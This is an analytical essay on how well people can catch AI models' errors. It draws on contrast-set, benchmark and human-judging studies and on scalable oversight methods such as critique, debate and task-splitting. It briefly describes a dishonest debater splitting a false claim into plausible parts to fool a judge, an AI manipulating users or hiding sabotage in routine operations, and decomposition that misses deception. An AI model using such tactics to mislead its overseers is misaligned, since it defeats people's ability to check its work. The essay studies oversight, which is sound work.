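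Every model did worse on the edited items. The smallest drop was 4.6 points, on a test of whether an argument supports or opposes a claim. The largest was 25.7 points, on DROP, which requires counting, sorting and arithmetic about a passage. The models were among the best of their time, and most were small language models trained further on a single task.

The edited items might have been harder than the originals, so Gardner and colleagues took four of the tests themselves. They used at least 100 original items from each test and one edited version of each item, and nobody answered items they had written.

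| Test | Model, original | Model, edited | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Does an argument support a claim? (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Who or what does a passage refer to? (Quoref) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| What follows in a new situation? (ROPES) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

People's scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points and the models' by 4.6 to 15.2. The film reviews are the clearest case, because people did almost equally well on both versions while the model's error rate rose from about 6% to 16%. The evidence from ROPES is weaker. Even the researchers scored only 73% on its edited items, perhaps partly because the scoring required an exact match. They were also experts answering the questions themselves, and reviewing a model's answers may be easier or harder than that.

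### When a drop points to a shortcut

A lower score on edited items doesn't by itself show that a model relies on a cue, but two of the tests provide more specific evidence.

In DROP, questions about which of two events came first usually follow the order of the paragraph, so a model can often answer them without working out any dates. Some of the edits reversed the order of the events in the question or the passage, or swapped their dates. Others kept the order and added a reasoning step. The model scored 47.3 on the reordered items and 67.5 on those with an added step, on a scale that gives partial credit. The score fell further when the edits broke the paragraph-order cue. If the edits had lowered the score only by making the questions harder, the added step should have lowered it at least as much as the reordering did.

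The parser chose the right attachment in 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edits, and got both right in 17.3% of the pairs. If all three figures describe the same 150 pairs, subtraction gives the rest of this table. The figures in brackets are what the same accuracies would produce if success on the original were unrelated to success on the edit.

| | Edit right | Edit wrong |
|---|---|---|
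| Original right | 17.3% (29.8%) | 47.4% (34.9%) |
| Original wrong | 28.7% (16.2%) | 6.6% (19.1%) |

The parser got exactly one of the two sentences right in 76% of pairs, compared with the 51% expected if the results were unrelated. A parser that always attaches the phrase to the same word, regardless of the phrase's meaning, would raise this figure because it gets one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong. A parser that used the meaning should tend to get both right, which would lower the figure. Gardner and colleagues also conclude that the parser has a fixed attachment preference for each run of words such as "demanded talks with".

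Contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, would not have settled this on its own. In the photograph test, the model was right on 76.4% of originals and 61.1% of edits, but on every item in only 30.1% of sets. Most of the fall from 61% to 30% comes from requiring three right answers instead of one, since the sets contained about two edits each. If the answers were independent, the model would get all three right about 29% of the time (0.764 × 0.611 × 0.611).

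Edited items aren't always easy for people, either. *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, asks where things are after a movement. People answered 84% of questions correctly when the movement left the answer unchanged and 68.5% when it changed the answer. On changed questions about depth order, they scored only 54%, and every wrong answer was the one that had been right before the movement, though this is bound to happen if a question has only two possible answers. A model that ignored movements and the person judging it might well both rely on the original positions. Frontier models seemed to do better than people on the test overall, although the two groups answered different questions.

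### The older tests of sentence pairs

Researchers had worried about such cues for some years before contrast sets were introduced, especially in natural language inference. In that task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither.

In 2018, two research groups, one led by Suchin Gururangan and one by Adam Poliak, trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone. These "hypothesis-only baselines" did far better than chance, which should not be possible without reading the premise. On a popular dataset called SNLI, Gururangan's classifier got about two thirds of the answers right, where guessing would get about one third. The cues came from how people had written the sentences. As Gardner and colleagues recount, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appeared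 in SNLI's entailment examples but often appeared in contradictions. This may be because "the man is sleeping" is an easy way to contradict a caption about a man doing something.

A hypothesis-only baseline shows that a dataset contains a cue, but not that a model which reads both sentences relies on it. To test for such reliance, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen (2019) built HANS, which targets the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. That is often true, but "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor". The assumption gives the right answer for half of the HANS items and the wrong answer for the other half.

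Models that did well on ordinary test items answered "entailment" to nearly every item in HANS. They were therefore right on almost all the items where that is the correct answer, but on very few of the others. BERT, the strongest of these models, got fewer than a fifth of those others right.

This comes close to directly refuting the strong form. A model that was bad at the task, or confused by unusual sentences, would have made errors in both halves of the test. These errors came where overlapping words pointed to the wrong answer, and a child could correct many of them. Word overlap was an unshared cue, which misled the model but not people.

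### Easy questions that current models still miss

Models have improved a lot since then, so the failures above are weak evidence about today's systems. But current models still make mistakes on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such questions in 136 families of four. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

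*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test whose original questions had to be simple to explain, answerable without special knowledge, and surprising for a strong model to miss. At least one of five earlier models also had to get each original question wrong at least once in four tries. Each original has variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic.

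The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which counted a family of four questions as correct only if a model answered all four correctly on all four attempts, 16 answers in total. On that measure, the five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. But all five scored 100% on a lenient version, which gives credit for success in any of four attempts.

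If a model made independent errors in 3% of its answers, it would get 16 in a row right about 61% of the time (0.97 to the power of 16). The real figure was much higher, so the errors must have clustered in certain families. But the perfect lenient score means the best models had no family they always failed. Their errors fall between random slips and fixed blind spots, and a model with a fixed shortcut would have errors more like fixed blind spots.

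Most of the errors also seem to come more from seeing than from reasoning. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, and found that extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, gives a finer breakdown, with misjudged positions, directions or paths accounting for 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects for 23%.

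Miscounting can come from a shortcut. In DROP, the most common answer to "how many" questions is 2, so a model that had learned this would answer 2 too often, regardless of the passage. A model with poor image recognition would count too many mugs in some pictures and too few in others. Headline scores don't distinguish these two causes. That would require looking at which wrong answers the model gives and whether they stay the same when someone adds a mug.

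Shortcuts are more likely to show up in the text questions. In one category of 52 questions, models must follow strict instructions that go against what they would naturally write. A model that gives its usual answer instead may be following a cue, such as the question's resemblance to a more familiar one. But this category is a small part of the test, and the overall result of 85.8% is mainly evidence of unsteadiness and poor perception.

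The questions aren't trivial for people either. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters had to answer each original question correctly, and that raters were right 90.8% of the time on a single attempt. The best models scored higher. A rater who can look twice, or compare someone else's answer with the picture, would presumably do better than one who answers once.

### Near-identical instructions

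Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, found a similar gap on instructions so plain that a computer program can check them. They started with IFEval, a standard test whose 541 prompts contain requirements such as a minimum number of words. For each one they had a language model write close variants, and used another automated check to remove flawed ones. A request for a blog post about sleep of at least 400 words, for example, became:

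- the same request in different words
- the same request with a harmless extra instruction about paragraph spacing
- a request for around 450 words

They then counted how often a model satisfied all ten prompts in a group. On this measure, GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models tested, fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to about 78%, a relative drop of 18.3%. The least reliable, a very small model called Qwen3-0.6B, had a relative drop of 61.8%.

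GPT-5's drop is smaller than one might expect from chance alone. If it had failed each prompt independently 4.1% of the time, it would have passed all ten in a group only 66% of the time. Occasional slips, some of them concentrated on difficult prompts, are therefore enough to explain its result.

A shortcut could still contribute. Models may have learned to rely on the wording of a famous test, a cue that rephrasing removes. Comparing average accuracy on the original and rephrased prompts would test this. A lower average on the rephrased prompts would suggest reliance on the old wording, whereas the share of groups with ten passes can fall even if the average stays the same.

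Two other results from Dong and colleagues suggest unsteadiness. In a pilot experiment with the model Qwen3-8B, changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make the model fail on many prompts. It is hard to think of a cue that would go with the right answer at 600 words but not at 610. The most effective remedy they tried was to generate several responses and reject the bad ones, which helped the small model Qwen3-4B overtake Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest of the open models. Resampling works when a model gets a task right on some attempts, but does little if it makes the same mistake every time.

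### Red herrings in an economics exam

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested whether irrelevant information changes models' answers. The test used 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer and a full solution. Akimitsu wrote a second version of each problem that included a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The typical problem was 226 words long, and the typical red herring was 37. Half of the prompts also asked for an explanation. Thirty-eight models answered each prompt five times, producing 45,402 usable responses.

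The models got 58.7% of the plain problems right. Adding the red herring lowered their accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not detectably reduce the drop caused by the red herring. That drop was 11.4 points for models that reason at length by default and 13.9 for models with no reasoning mode, a difference that could easily be chance.

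A model fails this test if it changes its answer, because the edit leaves the right answer the same. Most edits in a contrast set change the right answer, so they catch models that repeat their original one.

Something in the passage led the models to different answers. Random variation can't explain the result, because it would affect both versions equally. Akimitsu also measured how often a model's answer changed over its five attempts, and found the same average rate with and without the red herring.

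It is harder to say whether that something is a shortcut. Exam questions rarely include facts the student doesn't need, so models may have learned to use everything they are given, a rule that works until someone adds an irrelevant fact. But a longer problem may also be harder to keep track of. A third version, with 37 words that don't even look relevant, would help to separate these explanations. For now, the experiment is strong evidence that models respond to things they should ignore, and moderate evidence that they use a shortcut.

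How easy these problems are to check also depends on who is checking. An economist with the answer key can mark any of them in seconds, but most people could not mark them at all, so they don't belong with the mugs and the sentence about the doctor. The style of the response doesn't help a reader much. When the prompt asked for an explanation, models gave one 93% of the time on plain problems and 92% with the red herring, and the final answer followed from the stated reasoning 86% and 85% of the time. But the share of responses with *correct* reasoning fell from 58% to 46%. A reader who checks only whether the argument is consistent would miss most of this drop. A reader without the key might also think the red herring is relevant, and would then be relying on the same cue as the model.

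One pattern in Akimitsu's results runs against the claim about unverifiable cases, or at least a simple version of it. The red herring lowered the models' scores by 17.6 points on the quarter of problems they had separately rated easiest, and by 6.1 points on the quarter they had rated hardest. This is partly because a model can't do worse on a problem it never solves, which was true of 42% of the model-problem pairs in the hardest quarter. Once Akimitsu left out pairs in which the model solved the problem less than half the time, the trend was about half as steep and no longer clearly different from zero.

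Akimitsu adds that people are least likely to review problems that look routine. That is believable, but the experiment didn't measure it. If it is true, these errors would go unchecked even though people could check them.

### Why ordinary checking missed them

If people can recognise these failures, it may seem odd that they went unnoticed until researchers built special tests. The reason is that such cues are seldom misleading. Suppose that divergence cases make up 0.5% of natural data and that the model gets every one of them wrong. An auditor checks 200 answers at random and never makes a mistake. The chance that the auditor finds no failure from the shortcut is

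(1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. If the model relies on the cue less heavily and gets only half of the divergence cases wrong, the chance rises to 61%.

| Answers checked | Chance of finding none, if the model fails every divergence case | Chance of finding none, if it fails half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 37% | 61% |
| 600 | 5% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 8% |

An auditor who finds one failure may still miss the cue behind it, because a single error among 200 answers looks like bad luck. The auditor would probably need several similar errors to suspect a pattern, and the chance of getting three or more in a sample of 200 is only 8%, even if the model fails every time.

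Standard test sets have the same problem on a larger scale, because they usually resemble the training data. The parser that Gardner and colleagues examined gets 95.7% of attachments right on a well-known benchmark. They doubt ordinary test sets would ever have revealed its habit with "demanded talks with", because any particular three-word sequence is rare and experts take a long time to mark up sentences.

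Edited items are effective because nearly all of them can be divergence cases. If a model fails half of such cases, a test of ten edits will miss the problem about once in a thousand tries. At one to three minutes per edit, the test takes at most half an hour to write. Checking well over a thousand random answers would give a worse chance of finding the problem.

To build such a test, somebody has to guess what the cue might be. A random audit needs no such guess, and Gardner and colleagues don't expect even experts to think of every gap in a dataset. One solution is to have a very large number of people look for errors. Kelly and colleagues began by collecting widely shared posts on X and Reddit in which users had caught new models making elementary mistakes. In effect, the public had already audited millions of answers. This is roughly what one would expect if the errors were rare but visible.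 Errors that no user could recognise would not have appeared in those posts.

### What the method cannot measure

The writer of an edited item has to know the right answer before and after the edit, so every item in a contrast set or in *Humanity's First Exam* is one that somebody could verify. These tests can refute the strong form for the models tested, but they can't show whether the weak form is true, because they provide no estimate of P(divergence | unverifiable).

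A long list of silly errors also doesn't show that models fail *more* often on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that people found easy and some model had failed, so their test would contain easy failures even if failures on hard questions were ten times as common.

Gardner and colleagues say that a contrast set can show that a model doesn't follow the intended rule but can't confirm that it does, because nobody can write every possible edit. A model may pass because the edits tested the wrong cue. Researchers who plant a misleading cue during training avoid this problem because they know what the cue is.

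The red herrings suggest a way to detect some errors without knowing the right answers. Both versions of a problem have the same correct answer, so if a model answers them differently, at least one of its answers must be wrong. A person checking this only has to know that the added passage is irrelevant, which may be much easier than solving the problem. Researchers could make the same comparison on questions that nobody can answer yet, and count how often an irrelevant change alters the model's answer.

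This test misses any mistake that a model makes in both versions, so the human simulator passes whenever the added passage wouldn't change the person's mind.

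## How well people spot wrong answers, alone and with help

To compare the errors people notice with the ones they miss, researchers have to record both whether the model was wrong and whether a person noticed in the same cases. Several groups have done this, or something close to it, using questions with known answers. They counted all errors without tracing them to a cue, so their results help show where errors occur but not how many come from shortcuts.

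### People checking models up to GPT-4

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM families. All the models, including two versions of GPT-4, date from 2023 or earlier, and none used outside tools or reasoned at length before answering. The study's findings about models are therefore dated, though its findings about people are probably less so.

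The models did five kinds of task, and each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, the percentage of ordinary people expected to fail it. To set the scores, the researchers asked people in a first human study how hard various questions looked and compared this with how well they did. For most tasks, the researchers then picked a measurable feature that tracked how hard people expected the questions to be.

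| Task | Example | Basis of the difficulty score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 24427 + 7120 | Number of carries | 35 |
| Anagrams | Make a word from "ngiotuq" | Number of letters | 50 |
| Geography | Name the largest city within 98 km of Altea | How little known the city is | 93 |
| Science | What can shining a light through a diamond do? | People's own ratings | 37 |
| Transforming information | Extract the domain from an email address | Amount of text and of editing | 39 |

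The models received each question in 15 phrasings and gave about 4.2 million answers. Simple rules sorted these into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, evasions and text that wasn't an answer. In a second human study, people read a model's answer and marked it as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. Most had no expertise in the subject.

Models made more errors on questions that people expected to be hard, except for BLOOM models doing addition. But they also failed on some of the easiest questions. No LLaMA model got 60% of these right, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that can add 50-digit numbers but fails when a user types "Add 3913 and 92", then succeeds with "3913 + 92 =".

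The way models failed also changed. Early models often replied with something that was plainly not an answer. GPT-4 almost always gave a plausible answer, whether or not it was right, so its errors took some checking to spot.

People didn't make up for this, because they often accepted wrong answers and did not reject more answers as the questions got harder. Zhou and colleagues looked for a range of difficulty in which a model rarely gave a wrong answer that a person then accepted. They found one for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, but not for the other three tasks.

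Anagrams are the informative case because they can be very hard to solve but are still easy to check. The string "elmtweoascnednkg" has a difficulty score of 97, but anyone given "acknowledgements" can check the 16 letters against the string. If difficulty determined whether people could catch errors, long anagrams should have been among the worst cases. Geography questions are nearly the opposite. Anyone can understand a question about the largest city near Altea, but a reader without a map can't tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one.

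These results contradict the strong form of the claim for the models in the study, since people could catch errors on anagrams and easy additions. They give the weak form some support, because models erred more on hard questions and people were no more suspicious of the answers. But the support is limited, because undetected errors can become more common without people getting any worse at spotting them. Suppose a person misses 40% of errors at every difficulty, and the model is wrong on 10% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. Undetected errors then make up 4% of answers to easy questions and 24% of answers to hard ones, entirely because the model is wrong more often.

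### Where people and newer models both fail

Newer studies allow comparisons between people's difficulties and those of more recent models, but each has a weakness in how it measures either the people or the models.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a system to look for factors that sway a model's decisions but never appear in its stated reasons, such as an applicant's religion in a loan decision. The system uses a language model to judge whether the stated reasoning cites a given factor. To check these judgements, two of the researchers labelled 100 examples themselves, marking 79 as sure and 21 as unsure.

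| Model | Errors where annotators were sure (of 79) | Errors where annotators were unsure (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3 (4%) | 6 (29%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 (5%) | 5 (24%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 (5%) | 10 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 (6%) | 9 (43%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 8 (10%) | 7 (33%) |

This looks like the weak form of the claim, since error rates were three to nine times as high where people were unsure. But the answer key was the annotators' consensus. If the key is wrong on a fifth of the unsure examples, a perfect model would appear to make errors on a fifth of them, so some of the extra errors may be the annotators' mistakes. The errors in the left-hand column are more likely to be real. An auditor who looked only at the examples people were sure about would still have found 8 of GPT-5-mini's 15 errors.

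Word puzzles avoid this problem because each has a definite answer. Each puzzle in *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) consists of three Dutch clues that point to different senses of one word. For example, a football coach, an egg-based drink and a lawyer give "advocaat". Three people attempted each of the 200 test puzzles, and two of them attempted the whole set. The better of those two solved 61%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, solved 88.8% at its highest reasoning setting.

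| People who solved the puzzle | Puzzles | Error rate, GPT-4.1 (2025) | Error rate, GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | 43 | 68.6% | 27.5% |
| One | 47 | 50.0% | 9.6% |
| Two | 53 | 31.4% | 6.6% |
| All three | 57 | 21.1% | 4.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that none of the three people solved. Those puzzles are about a fifth of the set but account for just over half of the model's errors. How hard a puzzle is for people is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to whether the model will get it wrong.

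Nobody asked the participants to check the model's answers, which would probably have been easier than solving the puzzles. Van Noord and Voors examined the answers from one run that didn't match the key. Three were acceptable alternatives. Of the other 25, seven were blank, 16 fitted only one or two of the clues, and two were the wrong form of the right word. A blank needs no checking, and a Dutch speaker who tries a proposed word against each clue should notice most of the 16 misfits. As with the anagrams, almost anyone may therefore be able to catch many of the errors on puzzles that nobody could solve.

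Xu, Dahmani and colleagues made a broader comparison in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They gave GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people without special expertise questions on general knowledge, science, long documents and detecting deception. On the main test set, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items.

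If those three figures describe the same items, people were right on about 60% of the items the model got right and 29% of those it got wrong. The error consistency k between people and the model, the measure that Goel and colleagues used to compare models, is about 0.26. This is clearly above zero, so people did worse on the items the model got wrong. Some of the consistency comes from pooling very different tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, people and the model were both wrong more than 80% of the time. Pooling it with easier tests would produce a positive k even if their errors were unrelated within each test.

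Xu and colleagues found that people and the model had different strengths within some tests. In conversations where an AI might be deceiving somebody, people were better at detecting manipulation and the patterns of everyday fraud, while the model was better at detecting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. Somebody who always knew whose answer to trust would have scored 77.8%. The best practical rule, which sent questions to people when the model's reported confidence was low, scored 69.3%. On the deception tests, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Some errors therefore went uncorrected because nobody could tell which questions to send to the people who would have answered them correctly.

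### How help is meant to work

All these people worked alone. Researchers on scalable oversight hope that a judge with the right help could verify much more. Most of their methods rely on the idea that a judge who can't evaluate a whole piece of work may still be able to evaluate a small part of it, so the method has to find the part that matters.

In critique, a model writes down what it thinks is wrong with an answer. Few people could find a single mistake in a 300-page proof, but many mathematicians could confirm it once a critic had quoted the line and explained why it doesn't follow. A good critique can establish that a proof is wrong, but if the critic finds nothing, the proof may still contain a mistake that the critic missed. A critic can also describe a convincing flaw that isn't there.

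Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, adds an opponent, a second copy of the model that defends a different answer. Each side gains by exposing the weakest step in the other's case, so the judge doesn't have to search for it. Suppose a conclusion rests on 10 claims, each of those on 10 more, and each of those on 10 simple facts, for a total of 1,000 facts. In a debate, the opponent disputes one of the 10 claims, then one of the claims supporting it, then one fact, and the judge checks only that fact. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a false conclusion must have a false step and the opponent only needs to find one.

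That hope fails if the opponent knows the conclusion is false but can't say which step is wrong. A dishonest debater could split a false claim into many parts that all look plausible. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

Task-splitting divides the work in advance. People or models break a question into parts, judge each part separately, and combine the results into a verdict on the whole. How well this works depends on how much easier the parts are. If a conclusion needs 10 parts to be right and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance of judging all 10 correctly is the accuracy on one part to the power of 10:

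| Accuracy on each part | Chance of judging all 10 correctly |
|---|---|
| 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% |

A judge who is right 70% of the time on a whole question would do worse by splitting it into 10 parts and judging each with 95% accuracy. If every part must be right and the errors are independent, the judge would reach the right answer only about 60% of the time.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that experiments on these methods mostly measure whether the judge called a solution right or wrong, and much less often whether the judge found the real flaw. They collected solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors. Some examples contain arguments that give the right verdict on a program but misdescribe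 what is wrong with it. A judge persuaded by such an argument is marked correct without having verified anything, and may well be misled by the next one.

### Conversations with a fallible assistant

The early evidence was encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues let people question an unreliable language model by chat while they answered multiple-choice questions. Some questions tested specialist knowledge and came from the MMLU benchmark, and others were about stories that participants had no time to read in full. People with the assistant did better than people alone or the model alone, and they reported cross-examining it and asking it for specific information. The assistant often made mistakes and its users seemed to be catching them, which looked like oversight.

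In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts and found that longer conversations were associated with worse answers. If cross-examination had produced the gains on MMLU, longer conversations should arguably have led to better ones. In 399 attempts, people who got the right answer sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong, and accuracy was highest when people sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

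Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise went with the model's. An invented example shows why this would score higher than either the person or the model alone. A person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 60, getting 15 of them right, for a score of 55. The model gets 70 right, including 28 of the 40 that the person knows and 42 of the other 60. If the person answers the 40 they know and uses the model's answers for the rest, they score 40 + 42 = 82.

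The pair scores much higher than either the person or the model alone, but the person has not detected any errors by examining the model's reasoning. All 18 remaining errors are on questions the person couldn't answer. The strategy removes all the errors the person could have recognised anyway and no others, so the pair's errors match the strong form of the claim regardless of how the model's own errors were distributed.

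The benefit also disappears as models improve. If a better model correctly answers all 40 questions the person knows and 55 of the other 60, it scores 95 alone. The person following the strategy then adds nothing, because they can't recognise any of the five remaining errors.

The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy. People may have talked longer about harder questions, which they were more likely to get wrong anyway, and some of those long conversations may have helped. On the story questions, conversation length was unrelated to accuracy. Recchia and colleagues expected the strategy to be useless there, because people who haven't read a story can't already know the answers. The gains on those questions therefore need another explanation, and questioning the model is still a plausible one.

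### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. Each question had two possible answers, and without help, few participants could have done much better than guessing.

In the first, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 before answering. Half also saw a minimal debate, in which the model gave one argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly worse than if they had accepted its answers. Those who also saw the two arguments were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model.

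The main experiment gave people much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For every question, a participant:

1. gave an initial probability for each answer
2. read GPT-4's answer and its argument, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"
3. revised the probabilities
4. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI
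5. gave final probabilities.

Half of the participants also received six questions to guide their research, which GPT-4 had written to check that particular answer. This is a simple form of critique combined with task-splitting, since each question covers one piece of the argument that the reader can check.

The guidance didn't help. Participants who had it got 73% of the questions right and those without it got 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%, so someone who accepted all its answers without any research would have done at least as well as the average participant in either group.

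People could have scored 74% overall by accepting every answer, or by catching several of the 12 wrong ones and rejecting about as many correct ones, so the score doesn't show how many errors they caught. They also estimated the probability that the model's answer was right, and after 20 minutes of research their estimates rose on average, even when the answer was wrong. The estimates rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped people somewhat to tell the two apart.

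The participants' explanations suggest how this happened. Many treated the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. One wrote that nothing in the research "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and concluded that the AI must be right. Another didn't understand a legal question and leaned toward the model's answer because AI is right more often than not. Trusting an answer because a good model gave it is a shortcut on the judge's part. Such answers are usually correct, so the shortcut works for 36 questions, but it fails for the other 12 because it can't reveal an error.

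The research questions also varied in quality. For each of the 12 wrong answers, an expert judged which of the six questions would probably lead a non-expert in a useful direction. On average, 39% of all the questions would, compared with 55% of those GPT-4 had labelled as high priority. Many of the questions would have taken a long time to research properly. Some people may also have worked through the list mechanically instead of thinking about whether the answer made sense. In the first of two waves of participants, those with the guidance did slightly but significantly worse than those without it, though this didn't happen in the second wave.

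Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a newer model. For items on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, they showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, slightly above the model's own. It rose 17 points on items the model had got right, but only 5 points, which could be chance, on items it had got wrong. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. The help mostly made people agree with the model when it was right, which is useful to them but doesn't catch the model's errors.

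Neither study provides much evidence about the best possible help. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested simple methods on people without expertise, and that their results support few conclusions about scalable oversight in general. They also propose a harder standard for future experiments, in which any method is compared with simply accepting the answer the model believes. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model that had met this standard.

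### Debates before human judges

Experiments on debate had mostly compared it with consultancy, which is easier to beat. In consultancy, a single AI adviser argues for an answer chosen by the researchers, which is wrong half the time, so a judge who always trusts the adviser does no better than chance. Debate has beaten consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. There, a debater can point to the passage that settles the dispute, which gives the judge something definite to check. When the debaters have no extra information, judges who see a debate have not consistently done better than judges who answer the question alone.

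In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges without a hidden text. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. For example, somebody who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to accept a false statement about how the United States regulated them in the 1970s. Each judge picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then picked again. Each side of the debate had three turns of up to 100 words.

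| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the change with a single adviser was not. This is evidence that opposing arguments can correct people's mistakes, though the group sizes and starting scores weaken it. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the single-adviser group. With so few judges, the nine-point difference between the two final scores could be due to chance, and so could the difference between 57.6% and 50%. The debate group also happened to start well below 50%, which left more room for improvement.

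In another part of the experiment, people read debates in the same way before discussing them in groups. When Carro and colleagues combined these judges with the debate group to form a larger sample, 61.3% of the verdicts after the debate were correct, which is clearly better than guessing. Debate seems to help, but nearly four in ten verdicts were still wrong. If a case counts as verifiable only when a judge reliably reaches the right verdict, most of these cases had not become verifiable.

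The judges had some sense of which verdicts to trust. When they were at least 85% confident after the debate, they were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of verdicts met that threshold. An overseer could act only on confident verdicts, but this would leave most cases undecided.

Debate also wouldn't have met the standard that Recchia and colleagues proposed. Several AI models answered the same questions without any debate, and when the researchers hadn't given them a false belief to start from, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 were each right about 85% of the time. People who copied either model's answers would have done far better than people who judged debates. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because debate is meant for situations where the model might be lying, and copying its answers is worthless then. Still, the experiment doesn't support replacing a trusted model's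 answer with a person's verdict on a debate.

When AI models acted as judges, the effect of reading the debate varied by model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that just missed statistical significance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72% to 48%. A debate includes a well-made case for the wrong answer as well as the right one, so it can lead a weak judge to choose the wrong answer when that judge would have been right alone.

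### Parts that still need judgement

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the idea common to these methods has two problems when the question is as open-ended as whether a future AI system is safe. They don't oppose the approach, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, was among the three people who proposed debate.

The first problem is that when a hard judgement is split into parts, some of the parts may still be hard to judge. For example, part of a safety assessment might be deciding how relevant an experiment is when it used a small model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. No fact settles that, and experts may disagree. Existing methods assume that a person can judge each part correctly. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting still helps if every part is easier to judge than the whole, but say that nobody knows how often this is true of the research they have in mind.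 The calculation with 10 parts suggests that when the conclusion needs every part, each must be not just easier than the whole but easy enough that the judge almost never gets it wrong.

Xu and colleagues found a cruder version of this problem when they split tasks into parts. GPT-5-mini broke each question into about nine parts, answered the ones it was confident about, and passed the rest to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 on factual questions that required a web search. It fell by 42 points on a set of graduate-level science questions, and the method failed on all three tests of deception. The whole comparison used only 122 items, so each of these results rests on few. The method failed on deception because the sub-questions left out the AI's behavior. Given a conversation in which an AI might have been manipulating somebody about gardening,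 for example, the model produced sub-questions about gardening. Nobody was asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so even perfect answers to every part could not have revealed the deception.

The second problem is how to combine the parts. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of missing a real danger. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2 to the power of 10, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that would hide the danger from every study, the chance of missing it is at least 5%, no matter how many studies there are. Even if each study's stated uncertainty is correct, treating their mistakes as independent would then understate the risk by a factor of several hundred thousand.

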